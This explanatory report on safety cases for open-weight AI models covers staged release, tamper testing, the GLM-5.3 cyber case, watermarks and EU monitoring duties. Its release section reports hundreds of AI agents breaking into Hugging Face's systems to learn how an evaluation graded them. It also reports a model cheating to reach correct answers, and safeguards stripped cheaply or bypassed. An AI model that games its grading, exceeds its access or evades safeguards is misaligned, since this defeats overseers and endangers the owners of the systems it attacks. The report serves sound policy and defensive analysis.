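Worst-case tests matter most for deliberate tampering, where developers can't base a safety case on refusals or good behaviour in an audit. If the model still can't do serious harm after testers have tampered with it, developers can use that result in the safety case, but only for attackers with no more skill and budget than the testers assumed. A thief could tamper with a stolen copy in the same way, so a provider that never intends to publish its weights also has reason to run the test.

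For the clinic that runs the model unchanged, the worst-case result is a cautious upper estimate of what a jailbreak might achieve, but tests of the original model are a better guide to its everyday behaviour. The firm that fine-tunes carelessly needs a different test, in which the developer trains the model on harmless data and checks which requests it still refuses. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit includes sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless examples for this test.

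A forgotten agent with its original weights is harder to assess, because most of the tests described here measure how well a model answers questions or completes assigned tasks. They can show that an agent lacks the skill to break into a network, but not how it will use the skills it has when nobody is instructing it.

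## Release in stages, and use the controls that others still hold

Worst-case tests cover only what the testers thought to try. A developer that intends to publish its weights can learn more by first running the model on its own servers and watching what people do with it. In a staged release, it opens access to one group at a time and uses what it learns from each group to decide about the next. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2, an early language model, the canonical example of staged release.

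### What should permit each step

Thinking Machines describes a staged release that starts with defenders, such as security teams that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Later stages include monitored public access and hosted fine-tuning, and the last is publishing the weights. The company says a model need not reach the last stage. It does not specify what evidence should justify each step or what should halt the process. The conditions below are one way to specify both.

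| Stage | What the developer can learn | What should permit the next step | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the hosted model | Which real flaws it finds, and how far it gets in an attack | Outside testers have measured its full ability, and the owners of the affected software have shipped fixes for the serious flaws | Close the accounts |
| The public uses it under monitoring | What people try to misuse it for, and which tricks work | Attempts at serious misuse are rare, or existing open models would have served as well | Tighten filters or suspend access |
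| Customers fine-tune it on the provider's servers | What others can train it to do | Deliberately malicious training leaves it below a danger level fixed beforehand | Delete the tuned copies |
| Anyone can download the weights | Only what others choose to report | – | None |

In the monitored stage, the developer should count blocked misuse attempts as well as successful ones. The filters won't protect a downloaded copy, so the blocked requests show what people will do with the model once they can download it. This record is incomplete because the most careful attackers avoid monitored services.

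Thinking Machines would also give vetted safety researchers full access to the model's internals before release. If researchers receive the weights, one of them could leak them and end the staged release early, as happened with Stable Diffusion. The developer can avoid this by having the researchers work on its machines.

A developer can end a delay at any time but can't take back published weights, so it should require stronger evidence for publishing them, the last step, than for the earlier steps. However, while it waits, defenders who don't qualify for early access go without the model, and a rival may publish something similar.

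### How long defenders have

The lag between closed and open models is the time from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that performs about as well. It roughly indicates how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before anyone can run a model with similar abilities without safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a web application, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across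 about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders. But AISI did not use special methods to get the most out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

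Newer estimates fall in a similar range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several cyber tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a Lyptus Research study based on 291 tasks. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, where the lag is shorter.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
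|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 with closed models | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 with closed models | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open with closed models on cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed models on cyber tests | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open with best closed models on general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

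The estimates use different tests, so Barry's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

All these figures describe the past. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which crossed one benchmark threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That shows how quickly an open model caught up with one from September 2024, but it is weaker evidence of how long the next catch-up will take. In July, AISI likewise warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

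The lag in ability can also overstate how long defenders have. In its tests of Kimi K3, CAISI switched off the safeguards around the American closed models to measure the most those models could do. A criminal using the public versions has to get past those safeguards, so an open model six months behind may already be more useful to him than the best closed one.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks' notice

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios, the company had trained it for this on cyber tasks in controlled environments. During the hold, only selected security partners had access, while Z.ai tested the model and worked on its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows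 almost any use.

Z.ai's launch scores, which Baptista and Chen report, already showed that GLM-5.3 was a strong model, but most of the outside results came after anyone could download it. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the release, and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out Anthropic's figures.

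Three more evaluations appeared on 30 October:

- Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes simulated attacks run by the security company Irregular.
- Epoch AI's experiments on web browsers are the subject of Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

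| Who tested | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks on known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine (also ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: 0% |
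| Irregular | Multistage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Best result Irregular had recorded for an open model |
| Epoch AI | Attacks on current versions of Firefox | 6 of 6 | None succeeded on Chrome |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because it considered the model too dangerous. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well in Anthropic's tests. The gap of six successes in 410 attempts could be chance. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous, but Irregular's and Epoch AI's results are consistent with its findings.

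The score for finding known flaws deserves more caution. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, it found that GLM-5.3 had drawn on code remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Remembering the original code helps a model spot what someone has changed, so a test built on public code can exaggerate how well the model would do on private code.

The safeguards did little. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Irregular encountered no refusals in its tasks.

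Z.ai's hold helped its partners for two weeks, but it ended on a set date rather than when a condition was met. If the company had waited for an independent test, it would have had CAISI's findings before making a decision it couldn't reverse.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a way to judge how much a hold of a given length is worth. A head start helps only if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find another route to the same ability and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ, and the hold lasts for a time τ, the chance of this is

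μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The paper's baseline assumes that adversaries need about a year on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95 a year). At that rate, if defenders need a month on average to test and install their fixes, a two-week hold succeeds 36% of the time and a six-month hold 93%. If defenders need six months, as a hospital with old equipment might, the figures fall to 7% and 52%. The lags above suggest that substitutes arrive sooner than the paper assumes, which would lower all four figures.

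### Did anything happen?

On 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that warnings about open models had not been borne out so far. GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. As *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises his argument, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also wrote that even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk.

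Later that month, a run of critical flaws in widely used software was disclosed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might undersell an expensive period of turbulence. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

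The disclosures count against open models only if somebody used such models to find or exploit the flaws. By the end of November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) could list many more incidents in *Cybersecurity Monday*, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Their list includes the victims but not the tools the attackers used.

Lists of attacks can rarely show which model was used, because nobody has logs covering every offline copy and an attacker's code doesn't necessarily reveal which model wrote it. The lack of attributed attacks is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has done no harm. It is better evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because people would have noticed a collapse of public infrastructure even if nobody could identify the model used.

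### Sites, hosts and licences

Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on others to act. A model-sharing site can track who uploads a file and how often people download it. It can remove the file, ask people to identify themselves before they download it, or refuse copies advertised as having their safeguards removed. It can block exact re-uploads by cryptographic hash, and find many altered copies by comparing the weights. None of this affects files that people have already saved or put on another site.

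Hosting companies that run open models for customers have nearly all the original provider's powers over their own copies, but Epoch AI's experiments suggest that they make little use of those powers. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 attacking Firefox, and about as much attacking Chrome, without triggering a safeguard at any provider, including Z.ai. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say it was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack. Z.ai had called the model it was hosting risky, and it did not stop a customer from using it to break into current software.

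Hosts' statements about their logs may also be wrong. According to Nanos and colleagues, the security company Dragos found that several hosts that promised to keep no customer data were keeping it. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, then removed 125 services that had made the promise. The extra records might help an investigator, but a safety case can't rely on logs that the host denies having.

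A cloud company that only rents out machines sees less. It knows who pays and how much computing they use. It can switch a machine off when a victim complains or a court orders it to, but by then the attack has usually happened.

Licences can prohibit misuse, but they deter only people who have something to lose from a lawsuit, so they are more useful against companies that host models for others than against criminals. A developer could let anyone download its model but require these companies to filter requests, keep records and respond to reports of abuse. The MIT licence on GLM-5.3 does not include these requirements.

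### Fingerprints, watermarks and locked hardware

A fingerprint helps a developer recognise its own model. The developer trains the model to answer a secret prompt in a way that no other model would, and can later send that prompt to a service it suspects of running the model in breach of the licence. Fine-tuning or merging may erase the fingerprint, and the developer can't send prompts to a copy on a private machine.

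A watermark marks the model's output. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each point in the text, and the software that picks the token leans slightly towards one group, called green. Ordinary text contains about half green tokens. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, a detector computes

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, the z-score is about 5.7, which text without a watermark would reach by chance less than once in ten million texts. But anyone who runs an open model also runs the software that picks the tokens, so they can turn the watermark off. A developer can instead train the model itself to favour green tokens, though fine-tuning may undo this and rewording the text weakens the signal.

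Every copy of an open model would carry the same watermark, so the watermark could show that GLM-5.3 wrote a phishing email but not who ran the model. It would still be useful for measuring how much ordinary fraud involves a model, which nobody can do now, though the measurement would miss attackers careful enough to remove the watermark.

In principle, a developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can unlock them, and have those chips run only a signed, unaltered version with its filters in place. A customer could then use the model on its own premises without being able to fine-tune it or copy it in usable form. The lock could also expire unless the developer renews it. The protection fails if anyone extracts the key or the decrypted weights from a chip even once.

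A lock like this is an alternative to publishing the weights, since it does nothing about unlocked copies already in circulation. To stop those copies, chips would have to refuse any model without an approved signature. Nearly every chip maker would have to cooperate, and chips already in use would not be covered. Whoever approves the signatures would also control what everyone can run, including researchers and small developers.

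### Defences outside the model

A software patch works against every attacker, whatever model they use and wherever they run it, so it holds up without monitoring better than almost anything a developer can do to the model. Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before models like GLM-5.3 arrived.

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before the corrected version reaches users. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version came out and let it work for up to 48 hours. The model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the quickest attempt took 12 hours.

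In the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the flaw that the published fix addressed with a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported the second flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The attacks on Chrome failed, but Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better prompts or a better model.

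They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow against an attack that takes less than two days. Many other devices, such as old routers and hospital machines, may never get a patch. Anyone whose safety case relies on patching should specify which systems the model threatens and how quickly their owners actually update them.

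Biology has fewer such defences. One of the main ones is DNA-order screening, in which companies that make DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop someone who has good advice from an offline model but still needs the material. It fails if they have their own DNA synthesiser or find a company that doesn't screen, and it may miss a dangerous sequence unlike any on the list. It also doesn't stop someone who gets a pathogen another way.

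### The case for publishing, and the case for waiting

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best-documented example of a defender who needed an open model. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them. When hosted models refused to examine the attack code, Hugging Face used its own copy of GLM-5.2, which was good enough for the task even though AISI measured its cyber skills at about four months behind the frontier.

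This shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model that doesn't refuse and that they can run without sending evidence outside, but not that everyone needs the weights. A company that had already joined a trusted-access programme might have got the help it needed from a hosted model, though it would have had to send the evidence outside. Vetted response teams could hold private copies instead, but somebody has to choose the teams in advance, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important free software is unlikely to be chosen.

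Lower prices also help such defenders, though attackers get them too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that wide access favours defenders overall because there are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before they release it. He adds that skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation without AI. He wants the best hosted models to be widely available under monitoring, and American developers to publish more open ones. But he has also warned that private models could let criminals run teams of hacking agents that break into a victim's network and spread across it. The two claims are compatible if defenders adopt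 the models faster than criminals do.

Keeping a dangerous model from bad actors for a few months is useful if defenders use the time, as Project Glasswing did to find 10,000 vulnerabilities. A column in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep such models from bad actors unwinnable and argues that governments should spend their effort on better security, but a delay has value even if everyone gets the model in the end.

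Who gains from publication depends on who could get a similar model anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* assumes in its baseline that well-resourced adversaries find substitutes somewhat faster than ordinary defenders. After a year without an open release, about 61% of those adversaries and about 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so publication would add more to the defenders' abilities than to the adversaries'. But casual criminals have few other ways to get a similar model, so they would gain almost the full benefit of a release. Whether the paper's analysis supports publication or control depends on how much harm casual criminals do, how much the extra defenders accomplish, and how heavily one counts irreversible losses, none of which is well measured.

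The case for releasing weights also depends on the kind of danger. An open model helps software owners find flaws they can then fix, so a developer can reasonably argue for publishing a strong cyber model after waiting long enough for fixes to reach users. Far fewer defenders benefit from having the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens, and there is no quick fix for people who fall ill. If worst-case testing shows that such a model still has this ability, its developer should keep the weights private and give the scientists who need the model verified, monitored access.

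## Choose a safety argument that does not rest on monitoring

A developer that has filtered its data, audited its model and tried to turn a copy into a weapon has a lot of evidence but still needs an argument that the evidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope within which it holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The developer has to start by assuming that the system is unsafe and then show otherwise.

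Publishing the weights changes the scope of a safety argument most. Many ordinary safety arguments implicitly depend on the model having a fixed deployment setting and an end date, and a published model has neither.

### Six steps, with and without a host

Clymer and colleagues build a safety case in six steps. Suppose a company wants to offer a coding agent with a second model that checks its actions.

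1. **Define the system and the decision.** The company describes the models, the software around them, the staff who review alerts, and the people who will get access.
2. **Specify unacceptable outcomes.** "No catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the company lists concrete events, such as the agent helping someone make a biological weapon.
3. **Justify assumptions about the deployment setting.** These are claims that don't depend on how the model behaves. One example is that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service.
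4. **Divide the system into subsystems.** One agent and its checker could be a subsystem.
5. **Assess each subsystem.** The company estimates the chance that any of them causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. **Assess them together.** Many agents might attack at once, for example, and leave the company no time to respond.

| Step | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system | One known set-up, with filters and staff | The weights, and whatever people build from them |
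| Specify outcomes | Can include theft of the weights | Theft no longer matters, but harm from derivatives does |
| Justify assumptions | The provider can check and enforce them | Only those that hold without enforcement by the provider |
| Divide the system | The provider's own agents and checkers | Set-ups that the developer thinks others will build |
| Assess each part | With safeguards working | After tampering, with an attacker's tools |
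| Assess them together | The provider can see all its agents | Nobody knows how many copies are running |

The safety case should cover derivatives of the system from the first step. Clymer and colleagues attribute a catastrophe to a system if AI that is part of the system or originates from it was directly involved, and the catastrophe would have been unlikely without that involvement.

Losing the ability to monitor weakens the third step most. A host that assumes its customers follow the terms can look for breaches and close accounts, but a developer can't enforce that assumption this way once the weights are public. The cautious approach is to treat every such assumption as false and see whether the conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, the developer has to find someone else who can enforce the assumption and show that they do.

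### Inability has to survive tampering

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the main kinds of safety argument with reasons to believe that someone won't steal a diamond. Perhaps the person is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service says the diamond is safe (deference).

An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. The developer's testers list ways to cause harm, and for each one they design a proxy task, a safe task that a model would have to manage before it could manage the harmful one. For example, a model that can't open an account on a gig-work site probably can't support itself online with its own earnings. The testers then show that the model fails the task even after fine-tuning, that the fine-tuning was good enough to bring out any hidden ability,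 and that they are about as resourceful as real attackers. Worst-case tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss supply this kind of evidence.

An argument that a model is unable to cause harm can still include monitoring. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes such an argument for hacking and divides the risk into familiar and novel attacks. For familiar attacks, developers can test whether the model lets a technical person with no security training perform like an apprentice in the field. Nobody can list the novel attacks in advance, so the template calls for evidence that the developer will watch for them, revise the case if they appear, and respond effectively.

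After an open release, the developer can still read security reports and revise its safety case, but it can no longer take the model offline, which was its main response. Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for an open model may therefore need more foresight and more future-proof risk modelling.

Inability also becomes harder to show as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some dangerous abilities. They think developers will then rely on arguments from control, and eventually on arguments from trustworthiness. An open-weight developer can't use either kind, because both depend on the weights being secure. Once its model can do serious harm, the developer has to remove that ability, keep the weights private, or delay release until outside defences make the ability much less dangerous.

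### What the other arguments can still cover

Control measures work offline only if someone requires the operator to apply them. For example, a developer could install its model on a hospital's servers under a contract that requires the hospital to guard the weights, run the filters, approve risky actions and allow audits. The safety case for that copy can then include these controls, as long as the audits show that they work.

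In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could cause harm but claims that it won't. Clymer and colleagues name two main threats to this argument, which are rare inputs that set off bad behaviour and real conditions that differ from the tests. A host can widen access slowly while watching whether misbehaviour increases, and can use several models to check one another, but a developer can do neither for copies it can't see. Offline, the argument therefore covers only unchanged copies in conditions like those the developer tested.

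Deference means relying on AI advisers that judge safety at least as well as people do. Clymer and colleagues think current advisers aren't good enough. A better adviser could help a developer decide whether to publish the weights, but it couldn't monitor offline copies either, and the developer couldn't recall them if the adviser later reversed its advice.

| Offline case | Arguments that can carry weight |
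|---|---|
| A clinic runs the model unchanged | Trustworthiness in tested conditions, and control if a contract binds the clinic |
| A firm fine-tunes it carelessly | Inability after fine-tuning, and trustworthiness only once the firm has retested |
| Someone tampers with it deliberately | Inability after tampering |
| A copy runs unsupervised | Inability, with some support from trustworthiness if the weights are intact |

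A public release creates all four cases at once. Even if most users will be like the clinic, the safety argument for the worst outcomes therefore has to be that the model is unable to cause them.

### Catching one attempt doesn't stop the next

A host can learn from a near miss. Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy under which a developer shuts down all its systems as soon as it catches one of them attempting a catastrophe. If at least one attempt occurs, and attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

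P(success) / [P(caught) + P(success)]

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance of getting caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance of succeeding before getting caught, over repeated attempts, is 0.01 / 0.50, or 2%.

When the weights are public, catching one copy leaves the rest running. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this comes to about 63%. To get back to 2%, each attempt would have to succeed only about once in 5,000 times.

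Clymer and colleagues reject the second formula for hosted systems because developers react to failed attempts. It is a better approximation offline, but still a rough one, because copies of one model share their weaknesses, so their attempts aren't independent, and potential victims can learn from an attack on somebody else. The comparison still shows why a control argument that was adequate for a hosted agent may be far too weak for a released one.

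### A deployment window with no end

A hosted model's safety case covers a deployment window, after which somebody has to reassess it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes buffers for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and for further training with about a tenth of the computing used in pretraining. Once the model exceeds these buffers, the developer has to write a new case.

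If the weights are public, every copy will keep running even if a new safety case shows that the model has become too dangerous. The developer therefore has to judge before release whether the model will remain safe enough for as long as it could be useful to an attacker.

A developer that can't withdraw its model needs a safety margin to allow for better scaffolding in the future. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of a dangerous task. For example, a model that can exploit a software flaw once somebody points it out is closer to being dangerous than one that can't exploit it even with that help. The developer could estimate how fast better tools will shrink this margin by testing an older open model with the tools available at its release and again with today's. If better tools doubled the old model's score in two years, a safety case that assumes they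 won't improve the new model isn't credible.

**Later fine-tuning.** The case should state how much computing and what data it allows an attacker. Buhl and colleagues' example is a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, so an allowance of a tenth would be 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That is generous for a lone criminal but not for a government. If the allowance is set in money, the case should use future prices, because computing tends to get cheaper and the same budget will buy more retraining each year.

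Besides better AI assistants, later attackers may have better open models, in which case the old one will add little to what they can do. If a developer ends the period its safety case covers at that point, the case depends on somebody else publishing something more dangerous. If every developer reasons this way, none of them has shown that its own model is safe. And if the better models stay behind filters, an old open model could remain an attacker's best option for years.

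### Lower thresholds and three zones

In Concordia AI and Z.ai's 2026 framework for adapting risk management to open weights, Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions: where people will deploy the model, who or what could cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can withstand.

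Publishing a model makes the first two worse even if its abilities stay the same, because people can run it where there is no oversight and the developer can't exclude anyone. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

The framework then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
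| Green | Broadly acceptable, both for the model and for altered versions such as uncensored ones | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor through whatever feedback channels exist |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example to vetted researchers, or host the model while evaluating a release |
| Red | Crosses a red line for a particular danger | Suspend or postpone release |

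If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures outside the model remain, such as patches and action by hosting sites.

A model should leave the yellow zone because the risk has fallen or new tests have lowered the estimate, not because a set time has passed.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to report wider uncertainty for open models. The remaining risk depends on how long safeguards last, and tests have made safeguards look more durable than they were, as happened with TAR. Two models can have the same best estimate of risk while one has a much worse plausible outcome. Because nobody can reverse an open release, a reviewer should check whether the release would still be acceptable if the risk were near the pessimistic end of the range.

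The framework's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be. It relies on a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, which gives a developer under commercial pressure a lot of discretion. It also cites Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a structured release without assigning the model to a zone.

### Safe enough, or no worse than what already exists?

A developer can use an absolute standard, which sets a fixed limit on risk, or a marginal standard, which counts only the risk that the release adds compared with not releasing. In an example of an absolute standard from Buhl and colleagues, the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million per year.

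A good argument for the marginal standard is that if anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. Tse and colleagues use this reasoning to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Models beyond the closed frontier get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while those well below it get lighter checks.

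The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose 20 developers release models one after another, and each model raises the total risk by 5% over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total risk ends up at about 2.7 times its starting level (1.05²⁰). Tse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A firmer remedy is to fix the baseline at a date before the first release, so that the twentieth developer has to compare its model with the world as it was then.

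Absolute limits have a different problem, which is that nobody can currently measure risks that small. Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words because a number would suggest more rigour than today's tests can support. They also point out that individually acceptable risks from hacking, weapons and loss of control could add up to an unacceptable total.

Marginal reasoning can also enter an absolute standard through the definition of "cause". If a model counts as causing a catastrophe only when the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it, a developer can argue that the attacker would have used another model. The developer should state in the safety case whether the case relies on that argument.

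For harm on the scale of a pandemic, a reviewer should want a release to stay under an absolute ceiling, even a roughly estimated one, and also to pass a comparison with a frozen baseline. For ordinary fraud, where mistakes do less harm and existing models already help criminals, a marginal comparison may be enough.

### Legal duties to monitor after release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed current rules on monitoring. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may follow the Code to comply with the AI Act or choose another suitable method. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include ordering recalls, took effect on 2 August 2026.

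Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists several exemptions for open-source releases, but these don't free developers of the most powerful models from the main safety duties. Tse and colleagues note that open models with systemic risk still need evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reporting. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider if the changes significantly affect its abilities or systemic risk.

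The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to "appropriate" monitoring after a model goes on the market. Many of its suggested methods work without hosting:

- **Reports from outside.** The provider can collect feedback, open anonymous reporting channels, pay for reports of faults, and tell downstream companies where to send news of incidents.
- **Public traces of use.** Staff can search code repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model.
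- **Outside research.** The provider can support independent studies and community tests. It also has to give enough independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to or safer than one already judged safe. Publishing the ordinary weights doesn't meet that requirement by itself.
- **Its own hosted version.** A provider that also runs the model in its own products has to monitor it there.

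The list also includes logging everyone's inputs and outputs, but as an example rather than a fixed requirement. An open-weight provider can therefore comply by indirect means if it puts enough effort into them.

The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, which for offline copies may be months after the event, or never. Signatories also commit to checking sources such as police reports, the press and incident databases, so they can't simply wait to be told.

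If the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, signatories must take measures that can include withdrawing or recalling the model. An open-weight provider can't recall downloaded copies, so it has to do more before release. The same chapter calls for a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for people getting round safeguards. It also requires safeguards that can resist attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to distribute the model. *Beyond the Binary* likewise interprets the Code as steering open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

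The Code also ends the monitoring period when the provider stops making the model available, but downloaded copies may run for years afterwards. In the safety case, the provider should commit to keeping the reporting channel open after the monitoring period ends.

The duties differ in China. According to Tse and colleagues, guidance from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, calls on providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, explain the risks of downloaded models and specify prohibited uses. An open-weight developer can do all of that without seeing any traffic. In the EU, separate monitoring rules apply to high-risk AI systems such as some medical software. The European Commission's measures to simplify the AI Act include dropping a standard monitoring plan.

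### Start the case before training

Much of the work on AI safety cases deals with a finished model that a company wants to deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this differs from how the industries that invented safety cases use them. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence.

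They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided. This criticism is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention cases that begin before development, and to Clymer and colleagues, who say their method could be adapted to decisions about training. But both concentrate on deployment.

The criticism is especially important for open weights. A hosted provider that starts safety work late can still add filters and learn from how people use the model. An open-weight developer has most of its best options before or during training, when it decides what data to leave out and whether to put a dangerous subject in a removable module. If the safety team starts after training, it can only recommend an expensive new training run or a less durable fix. After release, the developer can still revise its written safety argument,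 but it can't change the copies people have downloaded.

The two groups also disagree about how to challenge a safety case. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write an opposing "risk case" and argue it in front of the reviewers. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither point is evidence that an organised challenge would fail for AI. At a minimum, the developer can list the ways its argument might be wrong, which Goemans and colleagues call defeaters, and let outsiders add to the list.

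### A reviewer's checklist

1. **What does the case cover?** It should identify the exact weights and say which altered versions it includes. A case for a public release that excludes derivatives leaves out much of the risk.
2. **Which assumptions need somebody to enforce them?** Cross out every assumption that only a host could enforce, then see whether the conclusion still follows.
3. **Does the argument against the worst outcomes rest on inability after tampering?** Ask who attacked the model, what they spent, and whether it was still becoming more dangerous when they stopped.
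4. **Does any claim depend on noticing a problem later?** For each promise to monitor, ask what the developer could do about copies that people already have.
5. **How long does the margin last?** The case should allow for better tools, a stated amount of retraining and stronger attackers, and explain where each figure comes from.
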